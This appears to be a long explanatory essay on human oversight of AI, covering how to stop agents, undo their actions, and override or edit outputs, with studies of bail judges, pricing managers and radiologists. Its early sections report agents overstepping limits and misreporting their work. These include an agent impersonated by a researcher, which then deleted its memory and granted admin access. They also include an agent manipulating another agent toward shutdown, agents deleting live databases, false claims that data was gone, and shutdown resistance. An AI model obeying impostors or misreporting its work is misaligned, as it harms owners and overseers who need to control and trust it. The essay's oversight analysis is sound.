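An agent that obeys every request to stop is also a problem, because people with no right to stop it may ask. In another of Shapira and colleagues' tests, a researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner, and began giving orders. This failed in the channel where the researcher and Ash had already been talking, because Ash detected that the researcher's permanent Discord ID number did not match the owner's.

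The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation there or the suspicions recorded in it, and it relied mainly on the display name and the tone of the messages. It complied with requests to shut down, delete the files that held its memory and instructions, and give somebody else administrative access. Several researchers had tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one found this gap. The study shows that such a failure can happen, but it was not designed to measure how often.

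Agents can also send each other stop commands. One researcher persuaded the agent Ash to adopt a set of rules kept in an online document that the researcher could edit. The researcher later added a "Security Test Day" on which Ash was to get other agents to shut down, and Ash sent another agent a manipulative email to try to get it to do so.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that storing the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions would partly close the gap on Discord, but an agent that works across many services may not find a stable ID on each. Perez would separately check who sent a stop command and whether that person may order this particular intervention. In his view, both checks and the mechanism that carries out the stop should work independently of the agent.

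Strict checks conflict with the idea behind the escalator button, which anyone may press. Perez gives the example of an agent that controls a kitchen oven and lets it overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account. He therefore wants physical equipment to have a manual stop that works without credentials. Designers can reconcile the two positions by treating halting separately from other commands. A false halt is often easy to correct, and in Ash's case the shutdown probably did the least damage. Deleting the files and handing over control were much more serious, and an emergency stop should not be able to trigger either.

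Some models have also resisted shutdown in tests, although Perez found only two cases of this among 1,213 reported AI incidents. Because an agent may obey an impostor or disobey its owner, stopping it should not depend on the model's cooperation. Typing "stop" is a reasonable first attempt, but the overseer also needs a control that the agent cannot alter or disable, such as the power to revoke its credentials.

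### Undoing an agent's actions

Stopping an AI agent does not undo what it has already done. What people can do about the effects depends largely on whether those effects are still within systems they control.

The simplest way to undo what an agent has done is to restore a snapshot, a copy of the system saved before the error. The person restoring it needs a good estimate of when the error happened but doesn't need to understand what went wrong. Restoring a snapshot also removes everyone else's work since it was saved. Replit, a service whose AI agent builds software for its users, offers this kind of rollback. According to its documentation, as quoted by The Stack, a rollback discards every change made after the chosen checkpoint, including the user's own edits, database changes and the conversation with the agent.

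A snapshot also restores only the system it copied. If the company with the invoices restored that morning's accounts, the 16 invoices the agent had marked as paid would appear unpaid again. The money would still be gone, and an agent restarted from those accounts could pay them a second time.

Shapira and colleagues describe a similar mismatch between two systems. A researcher told Ash a secret, a made-up password, and then asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting the whole email account and asked for confirmation. The researcher, not the account's owner, gave it. The reset wiped Ash's email setup on its own machine, and Ash reported that the secret was gone. The owner then found the message still in the mailbox on the email company's website, and had to reinstall the email software by hand. It is better to check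 the affected system directly than to rely on an agent's report that it has undone something.

Staging avoids much of this trouble. The agent prepares a change that takes effect only when a person approves it, such as a draft email or a proposed edit to a program. Until then, undoing the change only means discarding it. The seven payments waiting at the bank were staged in a weaker sense, because they would go out at five o'clock unless somebody objected. Staging works only if the agent has no other route to the live system and the person who approves the change has the authority to do so. The researcher who confirmed the email reset lacked that authority.

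When a change has already reached somebody else, people can only offset it with a new action, called a compensating action. The company can ask the ten suppliers to return the money or count it towards their next invoices. This restores the balance if they agree, but it takes time and leaves a second set of transactions to explain. Perez makes the same point about an agent that sells off an investor's portfolio, where unwinding the trades is slow, costly and incomplete. Compensation is sometimes easy, though. Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash could have asked the researcher to change the password. Any remaining copies of the old email would then have been harmless.

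Other effects cannot be undone. In a later test, a researcher posing as the owner gave Ash a fabricated accusation against a named person and told it to spread it. Ash emailed the accusation to its full contact list and others, and within minutes recipients were asking about the message. A correction could have gone to the same addresses, but people would already have read the accusation and perhaps passed it on.

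Leaked data presents the same difficulty. One agent refused when a researcher asked directly for a social security number in an email, but when the researcher asked for the whole email, it disclosed the number along with bank and medical details. The researchers had invented the data for the test. A real victim could open a new bank account but could not make the medical details private again.

An overseer can let an agent act fairly freely where restoring a snapshot would repair any mistake, but should require approval before it sends messages or discloses data. According to Perez, many agents now in use lack rollback and similar safeguards, so their owners may be unable to count on a repair even where one is technically possible.

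### Agents that deleted data

The best-known deletion happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's agent. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database during a "code freeze", after Lemkin had told it not to change any code without permission.

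Lemkin had tried to stop the agent before the damage, but only by instructing the model. The program still had access to the live database and carried out the deletion when the model requested it. Removing that access during the freeze would have been a halt at the tool interface, and it would have blocked the deletion whatever the model produced.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback was impossible. According to Vanlightly, a software engineer, Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data. LatestLY reproduces Lemkin's post saying that the rollback had worked, while Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual. In each account the agent was wrong, and Replit's documentation described the rollback function that it had ruled out. Lemkin might have lost the data permanently if he had believed the agent.

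Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced several changes. Replit began to separate development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system, and worked on a planning-only mode in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. None of these changes requires the model to follow instructions more reliably. The first limits what a mistaken request can reach, the second makes it easier to reverse, and the third is a form of staging.

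Two cases from 2026 show how little time there can be to intervene. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April, an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. In September, a developer wrote that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. This claim, covered in TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. If the claim is accurate, the agent was deleting about 470 files a second. An overseer who took 20 seconds to notice and another 10 to kill the program would have lost some 14,000 files, and would have noticed the April deletion only after it had finished.

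When an agent deletes data quickly, the outcome depends mostly on what copies exist. In July 2026, the AI model Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026), whose Russian news report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, presents the case as a lesson in the danger of unrestricted permissions. Somebody watching the agent might not have stopped it, because the command would have been harmless on the test database it was meant for.

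These reports suggest that an agent can do damage out of all proportion to its task. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that reportedly wiped a finished season, which had taken months of work. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent that also deleted a year of lecture notes. An agent has to be able to change a document to renumber its pages, but it could work on a copy and have no access to the original. The reports don't show how often agents delete things, because news outlets pick up dramatic losses and rarely cover a file that somebody restores within a minute.

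## Overriding a single output

An overseer who catches a wrong output before anyone acts on it has nothing to undo and often no reason to stop the system. They can override the output by rejecting it or replacing it with their own decision.

### Four forms of override

Overrides take four forms, and the main difference between them is what happens if the overseer does nothing.

A radiologist who declines to sign a drafted report withholds approval, so the report isn't released. With a time-limited veto, the output takes effect unless someone stops it before the deadline, as with the seven duplicate payments that would leave the bank at five o'clock unless somebody cancelled them.

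An overseer can also substitute their own decision. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes how at Zalando, a large European online fashion shop, an algorithm sets the prices of most products and managers can replace its price with a lower one. A judge who releases a defendant despite a computer's recommendation to detain them is disregarding advice.

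| Form | If the overseer does nothing | What the form requires |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding approval | The output has no effect | A process that waits for a person |
| Vetoing within a time limit | The output takes effect when the time runs out | A delay, and a notice that reaches the overseer early enough |
| Substituting one's own decision | The output stands | A control that accepts a different answer |
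| Disregarding advice | Nothing happens until the person decides | The authority to decide differently |

Withholding approval and vetoing both need a decision point before the output takes effect. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls this the critical window for preventing harm. Systems that only give advice have this point built in, because a person makes the decision. Substitution can come later, but then it changes only what follows. A manager who lowers a price on Wednesday does not change what customers paid on Tuesday. For some outputs, that is too late to be much use. If an officer reviews a system's mistaken identification of a suspect only after the arrest, the police can release the person but cannot undo the arrest.

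Of the four, a veto is the easiest to hold formally without being able to use it. The overseer has no real chance to object if the window is ten minutes and checking an output takes fifteen, or if the window closes at three in the morning. A window long enough for checking one payment may also be far too short for 400.

### Why an override should help

The argument that overrides improve decisions assumes that some of the system's errors are detectable, that the overseer detects them, that the overseer then acts, and that the replacement is better than the original output. Each of these four assumptions can fail separately.

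An error is detectable if information available at the time would reveal it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, distinguish diagnosis, where the truth can in principle be found, from prediction, where some uncertainty is irreducible. A doctor can check a scan for bleeding, but no one can check in advance whether a defendant will come to court. Some predictions will therefore turn out wrong even though nobody could have known at the time.

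It is awkward to ask an overseer to detect the errors of a system that the organisation bought because it performs better than people. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this point in 1983, in a passage quoted by EDPS: "The human monitor has been given an impossible task." *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, imagines a diagnostic system that is right for 90 percent of patients and doctors who are right for 80 percent, and asks how often the doctors could tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones.

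Some arithmetic shows why this is hard. Suppose the diagnosis is yes or no, and the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the system's. Among 100 patients, only the doctor will be right for 8 and only the system for 18. A doctor who overrides at every disagreement gains 8 correct diagnoses and loses 18. To do better than the system, the doctor needs some way to recognise which disagreements are among the 8.

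An overseer who spots an error may still not correct it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but according to EDPS, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records against welfare claims to find overpayments, staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because performance targets rewarded volume.

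Whether an override improves the output depends partly on how many answers are possible. If there are only two, rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. A price can take many values, so a manager may be right that the algorithm's price is too high and still cut it too far.

### Correcting errors and adding new ones

Overriding can make matters worse even when all four premises hold. The premises concern only wrong outputs, but the overseer also sees correct ones and may override some of them.

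If a system produces 1,000 outputs and 50 are wrong, an overseer who corrects 30 of the 50 leaves 20 errors. If the overseer also mistakenly overrides 4 percent of the 950 correct outputs, that adds 38 errors. The total is then 58, which is 8 more than without the overseer.

The break-even point is where new errors equal corrected ones. Thirty divided by 950 is about 3.2 percent, so this overseer reduces errors only if they wrongly override less than 3.2 percent of the right outputs. More generally, let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong outputs that the overseer corrects, and *f* the share of right outputs that the overseer spoils. Overriding reduces errors only if

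*f* < *h* × *p* / (1 − *p*).

The limit tightens quickly as the system improves. If only 10 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong and the overseer still corrects 60 percent of them, they can spoil no more than 0.6 percent of the correct outputs without doing net harm. With 200 wrong outputs, they could spoil 15 percent and break even. Even an overseer who corrected all 50 errors in the original example would do net harm by spoiling more than 5.3 percent of the correct outputs.

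Overriding reduces errors only when more than half of the overrides are right. Of the overseer's 68 overrides, 30 (44 percent) were right, so they did not reduce errors. An organisation can calculate that share from its own records if it eventually learns the correct answers.

The calculation counts all errors as equally harmful. If the 30 corrected errors were missed bleeds and the 38 new ones each led only to a second look at a healthy patient's scan, the hospital would be better off with the overseer.

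### Child-welfare calls with the wrong score

An accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to observe experts working with a system that was giving wrong answers, without their having been told. Such observations are rare because it would be unethical to set up the situation deliberately.

The county runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call workers decide whether to "screen in" a report, which means sending a social worker to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in". Workers could still screen the case out if a supervisor approved.

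A fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs, often as zeros, so some scores were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated what the scores should have been and compared both sets of scores with what the workers had done. They analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate.

The workers used the tool. They still screened in about 45 percent of reports, but more of these were high-scoring cases. They also often departed from its recommendations, screening in only 66 percent of the cases labelled mandatory and 57 percent of those labelled mandatory by mistake. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 percent of the others. The investigations mostly supported their decisions. Social workers opened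 a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the other families in that range.

The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. The drop from 66 to 57 percent is also modest, since they still investigated most of the wrongly labelled families. The study measures the workers mainly against the corrected score, which is only a prediction. Even so, this is good evidence that experienced people can override a faulty system's mistakes, at least when they are large.

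The workers seem to have done this without knowing the tool had a fault. Each override corrected one case, and the tool kept miscalculating.

### Bail judges

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. The law allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct, which means failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime. An algorithm scores this risk and recommends release or detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled between October 2016 and March 2020.

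The judges overrode the algorithm in 18 percent of cases. They detained 12 percent of the defendants it recommended releasing, and released 54 percent of those it recommended detaining.

These overrides are hard to evaluate because detained defendants can't miss a court date, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. Lenient judges also see more misconduct than strict ones because they release more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's release rate. For a judge who releases 80 percent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct would have occurred if the court had released the 80 percent with the lowest scores.

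The researchers estimated this by using the court's practice of assigning cases to judges more or less at random, which means the judges see similar defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score, and the behaviour of those defendants shows roughly how the whole group would behave. The researchers then extrapolated to the point where everyone in the group is released.

At the same release rate, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

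The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crime, only missed court dates, or only particular groups of defendants, so the judges' pursuit of other aims, such as preventing violence, probably doesn't explain them. The extrapolation is a more serious concern because it estimates outcomes that nobody observed, though several versions of it gave similar answers. The study does not reliably identify which judges are in the best 10 percent, so a court could not use it to decide who should keep the power to override.

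### Merchants and prices

Retailers, unlike courts, can assign overrides at random. Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) describes an experiment at a car parts retailer whose software flagged products for removal from its stores. Merchants could override the software and keep a product on sale. For each product, the retailer followed the software in some stores and the merchants in the others. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall, but raised it for products whose sales were still growing.

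Huelden and colleagues ran two experiments at Zalando, secretly blocking managers' price overrides for some products and allowing them for others. The first covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries and included only the half of the overrides they expected to perform worst. They ranked the overrides by comparing the profit margins the company's software predicted at the manager's price and at the algorithm's. Blocking these overrides raised prices by 30 percent and cut sales by 65 percent, but profit rose by 237 percent. The profit increase is so large partly because the base was small, since one group of these products would have made a loss without the blocking.

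The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked overrides regardless of their expected quality. Revenue fell on the products that managers had wanted to reprice, but profit did not change significantly. Blocking the half of the overrides with higher expected quality did reduce profit, which indicates that the gains from the managers' good overrides had roughly offset the losses from their bad ones.

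Each experiment lasted about two weeks, a short time for a business that has to clear its stock by the end of the season. Three of the four researchers also worked at Zalando. But the design avoids the guesswork of the bail study, because the researchers could observe outcomes both with and without the override.

### Doctors

The radiologists in the Moscow comparison raised so few false alarms that they cannot have been accepting every flag from the CT tools. They also find bleeds every day without help, so they had a firm opinion of their own to weigh against a flag. The comparison does not show whether they would have done better or worse without the tools.

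Doctors seem to be more easily misled when the judgement is more subtle. EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and an AI system suggested how suspicious each one looked on a standard scale. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants for fictional patients were less accurate when they received a wrong recommendation with a short, easily understood explanation. The explanation may have made the error more convincing, although explanations are supposed to help people catch errors. Neither experiment put patients at risk, and doctors may be more careful when somebody could be hurt.

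### What the successful overriders knew

The people who overrode well generally had information that the system lacked. In Allegheny County, the workers had heard the call, which the score did not include. They could also see the correct history in the county's records where the tool had counted zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that these workers had learned the job before the tool existed and could read the raw records. If so, workers who start with the tool may be worse at catching its errors, and the county would need to train them to work without it.

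The bail judges are more puzzling, because the skilled and unskilled ones had much the same information. They usually decided before the hearing, from a written report, without speaking to the defendant. The report contained facts that the algorithm ignored, such as the defendant's housing, a detailed description of the charges, and an officer's notes on matters like mental illness. Angelova and colleagues found that skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and treated its inputs similarly. They apparently differed in which of the additional facts they used.

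In a survey, the skilled judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money. Money matters because a defendant who can't afford bail stays in jail even if the judge intended to release them. The less skilled judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. In their decisions, they also relied too much on facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. The two groups had similar years of experience, but the skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The researchers call this evidence suggestive. The survey also shows only what judges believe they consider, which may differ from what they do.

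Zalando's managers follow one part of the fashion market closely and can notice a change in taste before it appears in the sales figures. But they set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm prices each country separately. The car-parts merchants probably had an advantage similar to the managers' with growing products, whose past sales are a poor guide to future demand. Mature products have a long sales history, which the software can use better than a person can.

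Extra information is therefore necessary for a good override, but far from sufficient. A person considering an override can first ask what information they have that the system lacks, and whether it predicts the outcome.

### Automation bias and distrust

De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake caused by automation bias, the habit of relying on a system's output instead of checking. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a pilot relies on a warning light and stops checking the instruments. In a commission error, the person acts on a wrong output, for instance by ordering a needless biopsy. Complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias worse.

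Its opposite is algorithm aversion, in which people disregard a system after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is still more accurate than they are. Seeing the same mistake repeatedly strengthens this aversion. Giving people some control over the system's output weakens it, and people will knowingly accept lower accuracy to have that control.

De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks and algorithm aversion in predictive ones. This fits the mammogram readers, who followed wrong suggestions, and perhaps the judges, who rejected many good ones. The pattern may also reflect which tasks researchers chose to study.

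In the example of the 1,000 outputs, automation bias reduces the number of errors corrected below 30, while aversion raises the number of right outputs spoiled above 38. A remedy for one can easily make the other worse. If a hospital warns its staff that the system is unreliable, they will probably catch more of its errors but also reject more of its correct findings. The overseer needs to get better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, and trusting the system more or less overall doesn't achieve that.

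People can follow a system's recommendations for reasons other than trust. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Albright argues that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, for example because a judge who followed it is partly protected from blame if things go wrong.

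De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which accountability reduced automation bias, but accountability to voters seems to affect judges differently. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so the judges were overriding less often without making more accurate decisions.

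### Green's criticism and the replies

In 2022 Ben Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Green concluded that they rest on the untested assumption that people can provide this oversight, and that the evidence suggests they cannot. Sterz and colleagues count Green among the critics who also warn that oversight can legitimise flawed systems. An agency can defend a poor algorithm by pointing to the official who can overrule it, even if that official seldom does so or does it badly. Green proposed that agencies show that people can oversee a given system before relying on them to do it.

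Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government.

The evidence may be more mixed than Green's conclusion implies. Sterz and colleagues point to cases in which people did identify a system's errors, and the Allegheny study is among the clearest. Much of the negative evidence comes from experiments. Walter (2023), who shares Green's doubts, cites an online experiment in which participants could neither identify nor improve incorrect recommendations. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that trained workers may act differently when handling a real report of child abuse. That is plausible, but the bail judges were also trained and making real decisions, and most did badly.

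Another reply is that the right policy depends on who is overriding. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single rule suits all the judges they studied, since the best improve on the algorithm and the rest would do better to follow it. They suggest teaching judges what the best ones do and, where this fails, limiting the discretion of the worst. Zalando's experiments point to a simpler method, predicting the quality of each override and blocking only the poor ones. This would be much harder to justify in court than in retail. A judge's power to overrule the system would then depend partly on the system's own data, and predictions based on that data could lead to blocking overrides that rely on facts missing from it.

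Better design might also help. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer the system tended to misjudge. Sterz and colleagues describe a method that does some of this sorting automatically. The system produces a set of possible answers that very likely includes the correct one. If the set contains a single answer, the system goes ahead with it, and if there are several, a person chooses among them. In some tasks this has proved more accurate than letting the person choose freely, though the person never sees the cases where the system is confident and wrong.

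Solove and Matsumi (2024) accept that people often review algorithms badly, but don't conclude that algorithms should decide alone. They argue that decisions about people involve moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to weigh, and may never be. Accuracy studies cannot settle this, because they measure only whether a prediction came true. But the argument doesn't show that human overseers weigh these considerations. EDPS reports an EU study in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some of them with advice from an AI system. They were no more inclined to follow a system designed to be fair than one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

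The field studies support Green's demand for evidence better than the blanket claim that people can't oversee algorithms. Results varied between judges in the same court and between products in the same shop, so an agency can't know in advance how well its overseers will do. Walter also recommends using human monitors only where they have proven effective for the case in question. A test of their effectiveness has to count the correct outputs they wrongly change as well as the errors they catch. Otherwise, the overseer who corrected 30 of 50 errors would easily pass.

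## Editing an output instead of rejecting it

Many faulty outputs are mostly right. A radiologist who rejects an AI-drafted report because of one bad sentence has to write the good sentences again. Editing the report keeps the good sentences, but it also keeps any errors the radiologist doesn't notice.

An AI-drafted report on a head scan might place a small bleed on the left side when it is on the right, and fail to mention a hairline skull fracture. The radiologist changes "left" to "right", rereads the report, finds every sentence true, and signs it with the fracture still missing. A radiologist who rejected the draft would have had to search the scan for findings to write a new report, though they might have overlooked the fracture too. Correcting the draft only required checking its sentences against the scan.

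*For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, also describes omissions as particularly hard to catch. Even so, human review of notes drafted by speech recognition cut clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent.

### Experiments with adjustable forecasts

Edits to a number are easier to study than edits to a text, because researchers can measure how far an edit moved the number and whether it brought the number closer to the truth. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to estimate how real high school students had ranked on a standardised mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. A statistical model made its own forecasts from the same facts. The researchers told participants that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and paid participants more for accurate forecasts.

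In the first experiment, 288 people each made 20 forecasts. Most had to choose beforehand whether to rely on the model or on themselves. When they would have to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32 percent chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 percent chose it, and when they could change any 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73 percent did.

The second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how far participants could adjust the model's forecasts. When they could change nothing, 47 percent of participants chose the model. This rose to 71 percent when they could adjust forecasts by up to 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68 percent when they could adjust by up to 2. People wanted some control but hardly seemed to care how much. Those with a limit of 10 moved the forecasts by only 5 on average.

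In both experiments, people who could adjust the model made more accurate forecasts than people who could not. This was because more of them chose to use the model, which forecast better than they did, and not because their adjustments were good.

A third experiment, with 818 people, separated the two effects by assigning everyone a method for the first ten forecasts. People who had to use the model unchanged were significantly more accurate than people who could adjust it freely. Those with a limit of 10 percentiles fell in between. Participants then chose a method for ten more forecasts:

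| Method chosen | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model with adjustments of up to 10 | 17.9 |
| Model alone | 18.2 |
| Model with free adjustments | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts | 24.5 |

These figures partly reflect who chose which method. But the researchers decided who was offered limited adjustments and who unrestricted ones, and the people offered limited adjustments did better overall.

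When people have no information that the model lacks, letting them edit its forecasts is mainly a concession to get them to use it. A company that can adopt the forecasts directly might do better without the edits. Dietvorst and colleagues reply that employees forced to use an imperfect model may become dissatisfied or push for a change. Participants who could adjust the model were more satisfied, and in the second round 30 percent of them chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12 percent of those who had been forced to do so.

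The first experiment also shows how strongly people anchor, meaning that a number or text they see first pulls their judgement towards it. One group saw each of the model's forecasts and could use it as they liked. Their forecasts differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for people who didn't see the model's forecasts. Anchoring helped here because it prevented very large errors, but with a bad starting point it would cause them.

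### Managers and sales forecasts

Company planners, unlike the participants in these experiments, may have information that the software lacks, such as the date of an upcoming promotion. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 sales forecasts and outcomes from four companies where staff could adjust the software's figures. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy in three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to bring larger improvements, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones.

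A planner's adjustment improves a sales forecast if it is in the right direction and less than twice the software's error. If the software predicts sales of 100 units and the company sells 120, any adjusted forecast between 100 and 140 is an improvement, including those that overshoot. An adjustment in the wrong direction makes the forecast worse, however small it is.

The same four researchers had given figures on this in an earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006). Three of the companies were manufacturers and one was a retailer. The researchers split the adjustments in each direction into a smaller and a larger half, and counted how often each went the right way:

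| Adjustment | Manufacturers | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Upward, smaller half | 55% | 36% |
| Upward, larger half | 74% | 61% |
| Downward, smaller half | 63% | 77% |
| Downward, larger half | 79% | 82% |

Planners probably make big changes only when they have reliable information, while some small changes may be reactions to random movements in sales, which people easily mistake for patterns. At the manufacturers, downward adjustments cut the average error from 47 to 27 percent of sales, while upward ones raised it from 29 to 40 percent. The median error after upward adjustments fell slightly, so a minority of large overshoots caused much of the increase in the average. The poor results of upward adjustments suggest optimism, and the meetings that agreed the forecasts included sales and marketing staff.

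Later evidence is less favourable to the planners. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to do harm, and large downward ones were the most likely to help. There was only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked, and they often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. A statistical correction for the planners' usual bias made the adjusted forecasts more accurate.

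### Radiologists who edit drafted reports

An editor can correct some statements in a report and overlook others. The largest measurement in everyday care comes from a group of 12 Chicago-area hospitals. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using an AI draft with the same number they had reported before the drafts were available. Average reporting time fell from 189 to 160 seconds.

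For every 100 words in a draft, the radiologists made a median of 31 word changes for chest X-rays and 63 for other X-rays. Colleagues reviewed 800 reports without knowing which had begun as drafts, and found no difference in accuracy or omissions between those written with drafts and those written without. Radiologists later added corrections to 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of the others.

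This is encouraging, but the radiologists could choose when to use a draft, and a sample of 800 could miss a small increase in rare, serious errors. An earlier pilot study, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), tested the danger more directly by giving radiologists simulated drafts that contained errors. Median reporting time fell by 24 percent with no apparent loss of accuracy. The researchers wanted larger studies before concluding that radiologists stay vigilant.

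Editing may help less experienced doctors in particular. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, reports by junior radiologists who edited AI drafts scored 4.36 for quality, compared with 4.12 for reports by juniors who wrote their own. A senior radiologist revised both sets before the hospital used them.

AI drafts are now often about as good as radiologists' reports. The review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large chest X-ray study in which readers noted missed findings in 18.5 percent of ratings of AI reports and 17.8 percent of ratings of radiologists' reports. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), 12.3 percent of AI reports and 11.0 percent of radiologists' reports contained a faulty sentence.

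When drafts are this good, much of a human editor's value comes from making different mistakes than the draft does. If a draft and a radiologist each miss something in 18 percent of cases, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss it in only about 3 percent. If the radiologist only checks the sentences already in the draft, the figure stays at 18 percent. In the Moscow comparison of head scans, the tools and the radiologists never missed the same bleed, which shows how much an independent reading can add, but anchoring on the draft makes the radiologist's reading less independent.

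### Doctors who edit replies to patients

Hospitals also use AI to draft replies to messages patients send their doctors. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined 23 studies and found that staff often ignored the drafts. In three live trials, staff initially used 12 to 20 percent of the drafts. In a trial by Tai-Seale and colleagues, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply, and sent longer replies. Garcia and colleagues also found no time saved, although staff reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covered 35 studies of drafted replies, found inconsistent time savings and an almost universal need for edits.

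These replies also show signs of anchoring. In another study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, Chen and colleagues had cancer doctors answer 100 invented messages. The doctors' replies became longer and more uniform when they had AI drafts to edit. The unedited drafts explained more than the doctors' own replies but recommended less direct action, and about 7 percent of the drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death.

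Most of the live trials used GPT-4, which is now an old model. Better drafts should need less editing. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages and judged that those from two systems run by the hospital would take less effort to edit than those from Epic, a widely used medical records system. The clinicians still had occasional concerns about the medical recommendations.

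A doctor editing a drafted reply to a patient can check every statement in it and still miss a question the draft should have asked. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, found that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36 percent of their replies, while small language models without special guidance did so in 2 percent. The models gave a medical assessment in 89 percent of replies, compared with 34 percent for the clinicians.

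### When editing costs as much as writing

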